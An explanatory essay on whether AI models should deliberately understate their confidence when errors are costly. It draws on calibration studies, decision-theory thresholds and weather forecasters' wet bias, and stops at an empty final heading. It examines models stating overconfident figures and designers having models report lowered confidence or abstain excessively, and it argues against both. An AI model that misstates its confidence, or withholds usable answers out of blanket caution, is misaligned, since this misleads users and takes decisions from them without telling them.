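# Conservative confidence in AI advice: should models understate their certainty when errors are costly?

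## What does it mean for an AI's confidence to be conservative?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can estimate how likely each of their answers is to be right. Conservative confidence means deliberately setting this estimate lower than the best available one, so that people act on fewer wrong answers, though they also act on fewer right ones. The closest precedent is in safety engineering, where designers often prefer instruments that err on the side of caution.

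Suppose a patient on blood-pressure tablets asks a chatbot whether a cold remedy is safe to take with them. The model says it is, with 90% confidence. The patient takes a remedy if the model's confidence is at least 85% and phones a pharmacist first if it is lower, so this time the patient takes it. If the designer had made the model subtract 15 points from every figure, it would have reported 75% and the patient would have phoned, even though the remedy and the model's evidence were the same. If 90% was accurate, then in a hundred such exchanges the lower figure spares ten people a bad combination and makes ninety phone for no benefit. That may be a good trade if the pharmacist answers, but it looks worse if many of the ninety give up and go without treatment.

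### Calibration, overconfidence and underconfidence

Whether 90% was accurate is a matter of calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a model as calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so no single answer can confirm or refute it. The table below groups 100 invented answers by stated confidence and shows how many would be right for three models.

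| Stated confidence | Answers | Right, if calibrated | Right, if overconfident | Right, if underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 9 | 16 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 35 | 45 |
| 90% | 30 | 27 | 24 | 29 |
| All (average 79%) | 100 | 79 | 68 | 90 |

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measures overconfidence as the average stated confidence minus the share of right answers. On the invented figures, this gives 0, +11 and −11 points. A more common measure, the expected calibration error, averages the size of the gap in each group and ignores its direction, so the overconfident and underconfident models both score 0.11. Telling whether a model is underconfident therefore requires the signed figure.

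Conservative confidence is a deliberate choice to state less certainty than a model's accuracy supports, whereas underconfidence describes only the result. Lower stated confidence is not always evidence of that choice. The eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested stated 88% confidence on average and were right on 79% of questions. Lowering the average to 79% would only correct their overconfidence, and conservatism would mean going below that. A model can also look cautious beside its rivals when its confidence is merely accurate. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, call the estimates of OpenAI's GPT-5 "relatively conservative", but on their 500 medical exam questions it stated 81% confidence and was right 83% of the time. The older GPT-4o stated 91% and was right 78% of the time.

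Averages can also hide where a model is underconfident and where it is overconfident. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a model that was right every time under most test conditions while stating only 75% to 85% confidence. On cases that mixed signs of Alzheimer-type disease and depression with conflicting information, the model was right in four of nine trials, at an average confidence of 73%. Nine trials is very few, but the pattern shows why subtracting the same amount from every confidence estimate is a crude correction. It would have made this model even more underconfident on the easy cases, and only a deduction of nearly 30 points would have closed the gap on the hard ones.

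Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. Confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Safe Probability* (2016) observes that a forecaster in the Netherlands who gives a 50% chance of rain every day will be roughly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone predict which days will be dry.

### A number, a hedge or a refusal

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish three places to look for a model's confidence. The first is the internal probabilities it assigns to each word or word fragment as it writes. The second is a figure in the answer, such as "I am 80% sure". The third is behaviour: hedging, voicing doubt or declining to answer. Most users see only the text, so the internal probabilities matter to them only if a designer turns them into something visible.

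When a model states its confidence as a figure in the text, it produces that figure in the same way as the rest of the answer. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do. The figure also depends on how the request is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found in its tests that, even with the answer held fixed, equivalent requests for confidence moved the score enough to change decisions based on a cut-off. If a designer subtracts ten points to make the figure conservative, the result may still depend on the wording of the prompt.

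Confidence scales can also make overconfidence hard to measure. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on Indian contract law, asking each for a verdict, the statute behind it and a confidence score from 1 to 10. Meta AI averaged 9.1, and in 31.7% of the 60 cases it gave a wrong verdict with a score of 9 or more. That is alarming, but the scale doesn't define how often an answer scored 9 should be right, so we can't tell exactly how overconfident Meta AI was. The prompt also told the chatbots to act as a senior jurist and give a definitive verdict, which may have pushed the scores up.

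A model's apparent confidence can depend on how it is asked to express doubt. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, short puzzles that the evidence does not settle. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the model is asked whether it is in the blue one. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of these puzzles when it could express doubt with a word such as "might", 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5, with anything below 5 counted as doubt. The researchers then amplified twenty internal features that they had linked to uncertainty. This corrected 32 of 34 errors in the "might" version and 30 of 82 in the "I don't know" version, but only 1 of 241 in the numerical version. For this model at least, the doubt expressed in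 words hardly appeared in the numerical scores. Larger models, or models that reason at length before answering, may behave differently.

The bluntest form is abstention, or declining to answer. A model can abstain by saying "I don't know", asking for more information or referring the user to a person. OpenAI, in *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that hallucinations, meaning confident falsehoods, are avoidable because a model can always abstain. But a model that always abstains is useless, even though it makes no errors. Researchers therefore report both accuracy on the questions the system answered and coverage, the share of questions it answered. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) notes that neither measure is sufficient alone.

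A model that gives cautious confidence figures will not necessarily abstain when it lacks the information to answer. Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct option in each of their medical questions with "insufficient information". GPT-5, the model with the modest figures, chose that option only 19% of the time, against 38% for GPT-4o, though GPT-5 did lower its average confidence to 69%. It remains open whether a model in this position should output "not enough information" with full confidence or offer a guess at close to 0%, a question that Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) leave to future work in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*.

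### Three designs that look alike

People who ask for "more cautious AI" may have any of three designs in mind. The first, which is the only one that is conservative confidence in the strict sense, lowers the stated confidence, so that a best estimate of 90% appears as 80%. The second leaves the estimate unchanged but gives an answer only when it exceeds a high threshold. The third attaches the same warning to every answer, like the notice that Michael and colleagues quote from ChatGPT: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

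The calibrated model from the table above shows how the designs differ. Suppose a user acts on any answer with a stated confidence of at least 75% and ignores the rest.

| Design | Right answers acted on | Wrong answers acted on | Right answers not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest figures, all answers shown | 67 | 13 | 12 |
| Every figure lowered by 10 points | 27 | 3 | 52 |
| Honest figures, answers below 85% withheld | 27 | 3 | 52 |
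| Honest figures, same warning on every answer | 67 | 13 | 12 |

Lowering the figures and withholding answers give identical results here, which is one reason people confuse them. The results differ when the user changes. Someone who can check answers easily, and so acts at 60%, would use 80 answers if the figures were lowered, but still only the 30 that clear the bar if the rest were withheld. However, the figures on those 30 match how often the answers are right. With lowered figures, an answer marked 80% is right nine times in ten, and a user who works this out can add the ten points back and undo the caution. The standing warning changes nothing in the table, because it is the same on right and wrong answers. If it made the user warier of everything, it would have the same effect as lowering every figure by an unknown amount. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense similarly point out that a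 model that hedges on every response gives no useful signal.

Withholding doubtful answers is the oldest of these ideas. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow's 1970 work on the "reject option", which weighed the penalty for a misclassification against the penalty for refusing to classify. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues built a current version for trivia questions. A language model proposes an answer, then judges whether it is true. The researchers convert how strongly the model favors "True" over "False" into a probability, using 500 questions set aside for this. The system shows the answer if the probability exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns "IDK". The researchers stress that finding a score that separates right from wrong answers, calibrating that score and setting the threshold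 are distinct operations; of these, only setting the threshold expresses caution.

The distinction matters in practice because better separation of right answers from wrong ones can reduce both kinds of mistake. When Terven and colleagues trained a dedicated component to judge the answers, coverage on one question set rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the share of wrong answers among those released fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second question set, the gains were too small to beat a system that always abstained. Subtracting the same amount from every confidence score cannot improve separation, because it leaves the answers' ranking by confidence unchanged and so adds no information about which are wrong.

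Engineers sometimes accept the strict kind of conservatism. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) describes statistical tests for forecasters and robots. If a system gives ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time, it fails an ordinary test when they contain that value too rarely or too often. It fails Valentin's one-sided version only when they contain it too rarely, so "benign conservatism" passes. Tan and colleagues use a milder form of conservatism with language models. Their training still gives a model the highest reward for reporting its true probability, but some of the rewards penalize an overestimate more than an underestimate of the same size. The model's errors then tend towards underconfidence.

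### Which mistake is the cautious one?

The last two columns of the table count the mistakes that matter for advice. A false positive here is wrong advice that someone accepts and acts on, and a false negative is correct advice that someone rejects or ignores. "Positive" refers to the advice being right, not to whether the news is good. Medical usage differs, because a false positive in a screening test is a false alarm. If a patient wrongly hears that a lump is harmless and believes it, a clinic would call this a missed case, but here it is a false positive.

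Whether lowering an AI's confidence makes its advice safer depends on what it claimed. Suppose it tells one patient with chest pain "this is harmless" and another "this is an emergency", each with 90% confidence. If it lowers both figures to 70%, the first patient now faces a 30% chance that something is wrong, up from 10%, and is more likely to see a doctor. The second now has a 30% chance of being fine, also up from 10%, and is more likely to stay at home. A rule that lowers confidence in every answer is therefore cautious about the model's claims, but it is cautious about the patient's health only when the claim was reassuring.

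Lower confidence is cautious only if doubt leads to the safer action. Engineering examples tend to hide this because they fix in advance which action doubt leads to. Valentin's robot is driving near a cliff, and more doubt about its position means a wider margin from the edge. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) treats doubt about a correct answer as better than confidence in a wrong one, and gives the example of a system that judges whether a plane can land safely. That works well when the answer in doubt is "safe", but doubt about a correct answer of "not safe" might let the crew continue the descent. A general-purpose chatbot gets questions framed both ways, often with no information about what the user will do next.

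The harm an error does also varies with the subject. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. They report that OpenAI's guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. A ranking does not show how many correct answers are worth giving up to avoid one error, and any case for conservative confidence needs that number. It must also address the warning in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) that if a forecast systematically understates the true probability, decisions based on it will be systematically wrong.

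The question is whether models should understate their certainty when errors could do serious harm, or whether people are better off with an honest figure and a stricter rule for acting on it. Medicine, law and finance test the idea in different ways. In medicine, overstated and understated certainty can both injure patients, who often have no way to check the advice. A lawyer can look up a case that a model cites, so doubt is fairly easy to resolve, and the penalty for not checking is well known: in a survey of 380 Indian law students by John and colleagues, 82% knew that submitting invented cases could lead to contempt of court. Finance has a long record of forecasts, including deliberately cautious risk estimates, that people can compare with actual monetary losses. Clients may also take a financial adviser's confidence for competence, and *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) expects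 them to do the same with advice from machines.

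## If wrong advice is costly, should confidence be lowered or the bar for acting raised?

When a mistake would do serious harm, a user who has an honest probability can require a higher one before acting. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, shows how high to set that bar. If the user sets it correctly, an adviser who also lowers the probability can only make the results worse on average. The case for lowering it therefore depends on users, estimates or advisers being imperfect.

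### Setting the action threshold

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they qualify for a tax relief, and it answers yes. Claiming the relief gains them £100 if the answer is right and costs them £900 if it is wrong. If they don't claim, they neither gain nor lose. The error penalty, λ, is the cost of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, so here it is 9.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, score language models in the same way, with +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If p is the probability that an answer is right, acting on it is worth, on average,

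p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ.

This is zero or more when p is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is the action threshold. The threshold is 50% when λ is 1, 75% when λ is 3, 90% when λ is 9 and 99% when λ is 99.

The tax claimant should therefore act only on answers that are at least 90% likely to be right. If an answer is 93% likely to be right but the chatbot reports 85%, the claimant rejects it and misses an average gain of £30 (93% of £100 minus 7% of £900), or 0.30 times the gain from a right answer. If an answer is 85% likely to be right but the chatbot reports 93%, the claimant accepts it and loses £50 on average, or 0.50 times that gain.

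Both reports are eight points out, and the overstatement costs more here because of where the threshold lies. Wang and colleagues show that a decision on the wrong side of the threshold costs (1 + λ) times the distance between the probability and the threshold. For the tax claimant, the threshold is 90% and each percentage point is worth £10, so overstating 85% as 93% costs £50, while understating 93% as 85% costs £30. If a wrong claim cost £700, the threshold would be 87.5%, and the same overstatement would cost £20 and the same understatement £44.

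The worst cases are more unequal. Rejecting an answer can cost the claimant at most the £100 they would have gained, but accepting one can cost £900.

The formula also assumes that ignoring the answer does no harm. In medicine it often does, because a patient who ignores sound advice may go without treatment. If doing nothing causes harm d, in the same units, the threshold falls to (λ − d)/(1 + λ). With λ at 9 and d at 2, it drops from 90% to 70%, so the harm from wrong advice isn't enough on its own to justify a high bar for acting.

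### Counting the cost twice

The standard argument for honest probabilities is that the threshold for acting already accounts for the cost of error. The claimant waits for 90%, instead of acting at anything above zero, because a wrong claim could lose £900. If the chatbot also subtracts eight percentage points from every probability because errors are costly, the claimant acts only when the true probability is at least 98%, which would be the right threshold if a wrong claim cost £4,900.

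The same deduction affects other users differently. Someone who stands to lose £300 should act at 75% confidence, but with the deduction they would wait until the model's actual confidence reached 83%. Someone who stands to lose £1,900 should act at 95%, but with the deduction they would never act, because even a certain answer would appear as 92%. If the model reports its actual confidence, all three users can compare it with their own thresholds. No single deduction would suit them all, and the designer usually doesn't know which of them is asking.

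Users who know about a deduction can undo it if a higher estimate always produces a higher reported figure. They can't if the designer caps every figure at 80%, because an answer that is 85% likely to be right then looks the same as one that is 99% likely. If the deduction is hidden, users can correct for it only by keeping records of how often the advice proves right.

### Users who never move the bar

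The argument so far assumes that people adjust their threshold for acting to the stakes, but many may not. According to Gizmodo's *Why do we force weather forecasters to lie to us*, everyone pays attention to a 75% chance of rain but nobody heeds a 10% chance, so some forecasters report the 10% as 20%. If people ignore small risks even when the consequences would be serious, exaggerating the risk may be the only way to get them to take precautions.

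The calibrated model from the previous section gave 20 answers at 60%, 50 at 80% and 30 at 90%. The table shows the total score from acting on these answers for a user who moves the threshold with the stakes and for one who always keeps it at 75%. Each right answer acted on scores +1, and each wrong one scores −λ.

| λ | Correct threshold | Moves the threshold: honest figures | Moves the threshold: figures lowered by 10 points | Always acts at 75%: honest figures | Always acts at 75%: figures lowered by 10 points |
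|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 58 | 58 | 54 | 24 |
| 3 | 75% | 28 | 18 | 28 | 18 |
| 6 | 86% | 9 | 0 | −11 | 9 |

Lowering the figures never helps the first user. It helps the second when λ is 6, turning a loss of 11 into a gain of 9, but leaves that user 30 points worse off when λ is 1. So a fixed deduction is useful only if the designer knows that the stakes are high and that users won't allow for this themselves.

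A designer who knows that much could instead withhold every answer below the correct threshold. At λ = 6 this also gives the second user 9 points, and the confidence figures on the remaining answers stay accurate. Wang and colleagues tried a version of this with ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. They used a simple rule, based on each model's stated confidence and the penalty, to determine whether to release an answer. At penalties of 10 or more, every model scored better under this rule than when it chose for itself whether to answer. Every average was still below zero, the score for never answering, so a strict bar doesn't give enough protection when the stated confidence is far too high.

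### Estimates that fail in new conditions

A second argument for lowering the figure is that the estimate may be unreliable, especially on unfamiliar questions. *TSNBench* (Debnath, Bujosa and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 939 multiple-choice questions about Time-Sensitive Networking, a set of standards for delivering messages on time in cars, aircraft and factories. DeepSeek-V3.2 without its reasoning mode was right 94% of the time and stated 93% confidence on average, giving a calibration error of 0.01. On Humanity's Last Exam, Wang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 stated 85% confidence on average and had a calibration error of 0.74, which suggests that it answered only about one question in ten correctly. Its average confidence was only eight points lower than on *TSNBench*, although its accuracy was apparently about 80 points lower.

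Performance can change as sharply within one field. GPT-5 answered 95% of the networking questions correctly. Debnath and colleagues also asked it to calculate the longest possible delay for messages under one of the standard's mechanisms. It came within 50 microseconds of the correct value for only 39% of the messages. Errors of that size can matter in these networks.

These results are a good reason to distrust a confidence figure outside the conditions where it has been tested, but they don't support subtracting the same amount from every figure. Subtracting one point would not fix the figures on the hard exam, and subtracting 74 would make the networking answers useless.

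If the designer can estimate how often conditions are unfamiliar, ordinary calibration can account for them. Suppose answers marked 95% are right 95% of the time on familiar questions and 70% of the time on unfamiliar ones. One in five of these questions is unfamiliar, and the system can't tell which. Overall, 90% of the answers are right, so 90% is the calibrated figure. Only this average matters in deciding whether to act, because the expected value of acting rises linearly with the probability. Reporting 90% corrects an overconfident figure and isn't conservative in the sense used here.

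The argument for stating lower confidence applies when nobody can estimate how common the unfamiliar questions are. The worst case then matters more. With λ at 9, accepting a bad answer can do nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one, so someone who mainly wants to avoid disaster has a reason to lean towards doubt. But if followed strictly, this reasoning would reject every answer that might be wrong. A range such as "70% to 95%, because this is unlike the questions I was tested on" would be more useful to the user than a single low number.

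### Advisers who take the blame only for errors

Advisers may also have reasons of their own to sound unsure. Clients complain when they lose money on bad advice, but may never find out that advice they ignored was good. Suppose blame for an error hurts the adviser 19 times as much as a success helps, while the client's own λ is 9. The adviser wants the client to act only at 95% confidence or above, although the client's threshold is 90%. If the adviser subtracts five points from every figure, the client will reject answers whose true confidence is between 90% and 95%, even though acting on them would benefit the client on average.

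This explains why advisers hedge, but it doesn't show that hedging is good for clients. The case for hedging is stronger when an error would hurt other people. A tired driver who asks whether it is safe to drive home may give too little weight to everyone else on the road, and the adviser's higher λ may be closer to the right one. Even then, the adviser could state that concern openly instead of changing the probability.

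### "Safe" calibration

Some engineers measure confidence in a way that favors underconfidence over overconfidence. The proposal for "safe" calibration in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* comes from target tracking, in which software estimates the position of a moving object from noisy measurements. An overconfident tracker gives too much weight to its earlier estimates and too little to new measurements, so it can lose the object, while an underconfident one is less efficient but safer.

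For a yes-or-no question, the metric scores each prediction as

(q − x) × ln(q/(1 − q)),

where q is the stated probability of "yes", and x is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no. Positive scores indicate overconfidence and negative ones underconfidence. A prediction of 99% scores about +4.55 if it is wrong. A right prediction can never score below about −0.28, which it does when the stated probability is 78%. One very confident error therefore counts for as much as 16 of the most underconfident right answers.

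This makes the metric good at finding rare but confident mistakes. A program for detecting hate speech in Portuguese had an ordinary calibration error of only 0.08, but it scored 0.48 on the new metric because some of its most confident predictions were wrong.

However, a model that is always certain and always right scores zero, and so does one that assigns 50% to everything. The metric's inventors recommend looking at each band of confidence separately to tell such models apart, and they accept that excessive caution is "statistically inefficient". Because positive and negative scores offset each other, a model with one wrong answer at 99% and 16 right ones at 78% would also score almost zero and so look safe. The formula also omits λ, so it favors doubt to the same degree whether an error does twice as much harm as a right answer does good or two hundred times as much. It therefore can't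 show how much caution a particular decision needs.

### Does underconfidence merely prompt a check?

Debnath and colleagues defend underconfidence on the grounds that a confidently wrong model may mislead a network engineer, whereas one that sounds unsure of a correct answer only "prompts additional verification". They judge OpenAI's o3 the safest of their 16 models in this respect. It was right 94.7% of the time but stated only 75% confidence on average, which gave it the worst ordinary calibration error of the group. But it stated at least 80% confidence on just 3.4% of its wrong answers, while DeepSeek-V3.2, the best calibrated model, did so on 96.4% of its wrong answers.

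This measure almost automatically favors low confidence figures. A model that never gave a figure above 79% would have made no high-confidence errors, however inaccurate its answers, while every error by a perfectly calibrated model that always gave 94% would have counted as one. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. On the Brier score, o3 ranked tenth of the 16.

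Whether a prompt to verify is harmless depends on the burden of checking. Suppose a check always reveals whether the answer is right, and its burden is k, in units of one right answer. Checking first is then worth p − k on average, and acting at once is worth p − λ(1 − p), so checking is better when k is less than λ(1 − p).

With o3's accuracy and λ at 9, a check is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 0.48. About 50 of the 939 answers are wrong, and acting on them would cost about 450. Checking every answer would cost 94 at 0.1 per check, but 563 at 0.6 per check, which is more than the errors would cost. With λ at 1, the limit falls to about 0.05. So Debnath and colleagues' claim holds when checks cost little or errors cost a great deal.

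But in those cases an honest figure is enough. A user who saw 94.7% on every answer, and knew the costs, would also check whenever a check cost less than 0.48. Lowering the figure to 75% changes this user's behaviour only when a check costs more than that. If it costs between 0.48 and 0.75, the user makes checks that aren't worth it. If it costs more than 0.75, the user stops using the answers and forgoes an average of 0.47 on each.

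Underconfidence could still help engineers who don't make this calculation and would otherwise trust anything above, say, 80%. It also suits engineering because engineers have other ways to verify an answer. Debnath and colleagues obtained the correct delays from established formulas and a verified solver, and an engineer could use the same tools to check a model's figure. A patient who can't get an appointment has no such tools, so prompting them to verify the answer may amount to refusing to give one.

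### Putting the stakes into the score

A score can penalize overconfidence more heavily and still reward honest figures. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) do this in *ECUASn* with a family of scores for systems that give both an answer and a measure of uncertainty. They start from a cost scheme they trace to a 1957 paper by Chow on character recognition. In its simplest form, accepting a right answer costs 0, accepting a wrong one costs 1 and rejecting any answer costs γ. This is the tax claimant's problem in different units, with γ equal to 1/(1 + λ). When λ is 9, γ is 0.1, and the user should accept an answer if the chance of error is at most 10%.

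Designers rarely know γ, since it varies between users and even between questions. An ECUAS score is therefore a weighted average of the losses of hypothetical users with every possible γ, each of whom accepts or rejects the answer based on its reported uncertainty. The number n sets the weights. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 when wrong answers could do severe harm, because it gives the most weight to users with a small γ, for whom errors cause large losses.

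For open-ended questions with n = 0, the penalty for reporting a chance of error u is u if the answer is right and u − ln(u) if it is wrong. At 99% confidence, the penalty is 0.01 for a right answer and 4.62 for a wrong one, so confident errors are still penalized heavily. But reporting 50% confidence no longer avoids a penalty, which is now 0.50 for a right answer and 1.19 for a wrong one.

In the tax example, reporting 85% for an answer that is 93% likely to be right raises the expected loss by 0.027, compared with reporting 93%. Reporting 93% for an answer that is 85% likely to be right raises it by 0.034, compared with reporting 85%. Overstatement is penalized more, as advocates of safe calibration want, but reporting the true probability still gives the lowest expected loss in both cases. The extra concern about errors changes how much each imagined user counts, without giving the system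 a reason to misstate its confidence.

This matters because a popular alternative ignores miscalibration. That metric is the area under the curve of error rate against coverage as the threshold moves, and it depends only on how the system ranks its answers. Subtracting ten points from every confidence figure would leave it unchanged. Estienne and colleagues compared two ways of obtaining confidence from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 455 trivia questions. The area was nearly the same for both, at 0.024 when the model stated its confidence and 0.025 when the researchers used its internal probabilities. On ECUAS with n = 0, where lower is also better, the stated figures scored 0.46 and the internal probabilities 0.27.

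The scores assume that users choose their thresholds for acting to minimize their expected cost. Someone who acts at 75% confidence whatever the stakes isn't doing that. ECUAS therefore shows how to evaluate honest confidence when stakes differ, but not that honest confidence is best for people who don't adjust their thresholds to the stakes.

### The weather forecasters' wet bias

Rain forecasts by The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster, are a well-known example of figures that lean towards caution. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) compared about 169,000 of these forecasts with rainfall records from 42 locations over 14 months. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated, so the exaggeration mainly affected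 small chances.

The channel understated its confidence in dry weather, giving an 80% chance of a dry day when the true figure was 94.5%. Suppose a wet picnic is nine times as bad as a dry one is good, so the organizer needs a 90% chance of dry weather to go ahead. Given the 80% forecast, the organizer cancels and loses, on average, 0.45 times the value of a dry picnic. Someone who needs only a 75% chance would go ahead with either figure.

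Some accounts describe the bias as deliberate. In a passage of *The Signal and the Noise* quoted by Econlib, the statistician Nate Silver writes that The Weather Channel admits to the bias and that the reason is economic. People curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic, but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. Bruce Rose, a meteorologist at the channel, told Silver that if its forecasts had no bias "we'd probably be in trouble". ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) also describes the "wet bias" as a deliberate exaggeration, at both The Weather Channel and AccuWeather. This is not independent support, because Silver used ForecastWatch's analysis for his book.

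Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose, suggest instead that the bias could be a by-product of the channel's software. Forecasters didn't set the probabilities directly. They changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and the software adjusted the numbers to match. It appeared to treat all chances below 30% as "dry" and nearly equivalent. Both accounts may be true, because a company has little reason to fix a fault that reduces complaints.

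The bias was also less general than its reputation suggests. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010, this time leaving out same-day forecasts. Averaged over forecasts one to nine days ahead, The Weather Channel's chance of rain was about one percentage point too low. Its next-day forecasts were still too high, by about three points in the cooler half of the year and less than one in the warmer half. The public National Weather Service's chances were three to five points too low on average, although ForecastWatch describes its forecasts as closer to the actual rainfall. Part of that gap may arise because the Service does not display a 0% chance and rarely displays 10%, and the researchers counted a missing figure as zero.

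The later work also shows that a bias can be hard to undo. Bickel and colleagues published tables that convert the channel's stated chances of rain into observed frequencies. In one table, for California and Nevada, rain followed a stated 20% chance 16% of the time, a 50% chance 50% of the time, and a 60% chance only 46% of the time. Because rain was less frequent at a stated 60% than at 50%, no simple reduction would correct the forecasts. Bickel and colleagues remark that few users would know how to make such corrections without their results.

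The example partly supports the argument about blame, since viewers' complaints seem to have shaped the forecasts, or at least the willingness to leave them uncorrected. It gives less support to the idea that a bias protects the public. Exaggerating the chance of rain is cautious for someone planning a picnic, but a gardener who relies on the forecast and doesn't water the plants may lose them.

### Is it honest to report a lower probability?

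If a system's best estimate is 90% and it reports 80%, it misstates what its own evidence supports. Gizmodo's headline calls the equivalent practice in weather forecasting lying. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes the meteorologist Murphy, who wrote in 1993 that ignoring uncertainty in a forecast is "an extreme form of inconsistency" and greatly reduces the forecast's value. Murphy was criticizing forecasts that leave out doubt, but if a forecast should match the forecaster's judgement, adding doubt the forecaster doesn't have is also a fault. Lowering the reported figure also takes part of the decision away from users without telling them, and those who find out may stop trusting figures that are accurate.

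A designer could answer this objection by disclosing the deduction. A notice that all figures are ten points low would remove the deception, but it would also let careful users add the ten points back. The deduction would then affect only people who missed the notice or didn't understand it, and this reliance on users' ignorance is what makes it objectionable in the first place.

Labelling the number as a lower bound avoids this problem. If the best estimate is 90%, "at least 80%" is true, and engineers often quote limits this way. But it gives less information than the estimate, so someone whose threshold is 85% would still need to ask for the actual figure.

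Another reply is that a language model may not hold any particular probability. Its stated confidence can change with the wording of the request, as the previous section described, so it may have no real belief to hide. But the designer can still compare the model's past confidence figures with past results and work out which figure would be accurate. If the designer chooses a lower one, the objection applies to the designer, even if the model believes nothing.

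If people misread accurate numbers, that is a reason to explain the risk better, which an adviser can do without changing the number. This answers the most sympathetic defence of understating certainty, which is that people who treat a 10% risk as no risk may be better prepared if a forecaster says 20%. The chatbot, for example, could tell the tax claimant that it is 93% sure, that a mistake would cost £900, and that it is worth paying up to £63 to have someone check.

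## Are current language models overconfident, and do they grow cautious when told that errors are costly?

A strict rule for acting on advice protects people only if the model's stated confidence is roughly accurate, and in most published tests it isn't. Language models tend to overstate their confidence on hard questions and understate it on easy ones. In tests of models from 2024 and 2025, warning them of a heavy penalty for wrong answers did little to make them more cautious.

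### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Michael and colleagues measured an average of nine points of overconfidence across eleven models, but the errors went in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school entrance exam, of which they solved 59%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did well, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

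To separate difficulty from subject matter, the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which every question has the same form. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at which that person will die and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the real chance for any guess. The models' stated confidence averaged 34.2% when the guess had to be within one year, where the real chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% when it had to be within 20 years, where the real chance was 92.0%. The chance of being right therefore rose by 82 percentage points between the hardest version and the easiest, but stated confidence rose by only 46. People show the same pattern. Michael and colleagues attribute both results to noise, since confidence is an imperfect signal of accuracy and so moves less than accuracy does.

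Models that reason at length before answering did much better. The five in the study, among them OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, stated 53.5% confidence on LifeEval when their real chance of being right was 54.2%. The six ordinary chat models stated 66.5% when their real chance was 52.8%. The chat models also gave multiples of five 91% of the time. If an error penalty of 99 calls for 99% confidence, a model that reports only 95% or 100% can't show whether its confidence is 98% or 99%. LifeEval is an unusual task, though, and the models may have seen the life tables in training.

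A newer test, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found large differences between models of the same generation. It put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and scored their stated confidence with the Brier score, on which lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, mainly because it was far too confident about spatial puzzles and the exact wording of well-known books.

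Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question. One category asked for facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models reported 25% confidence on these, the right figure for a pure guess, but were correct more often than that. The wrong options may have hinted at the right answer, in which case the models' doubt was reasonable and the test was flawed. Small differences between models mean little, because each category has only 50 questions and the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

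Users have to rely on outside tests like these because developers publish few of their own. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Where the extra confidence comes from

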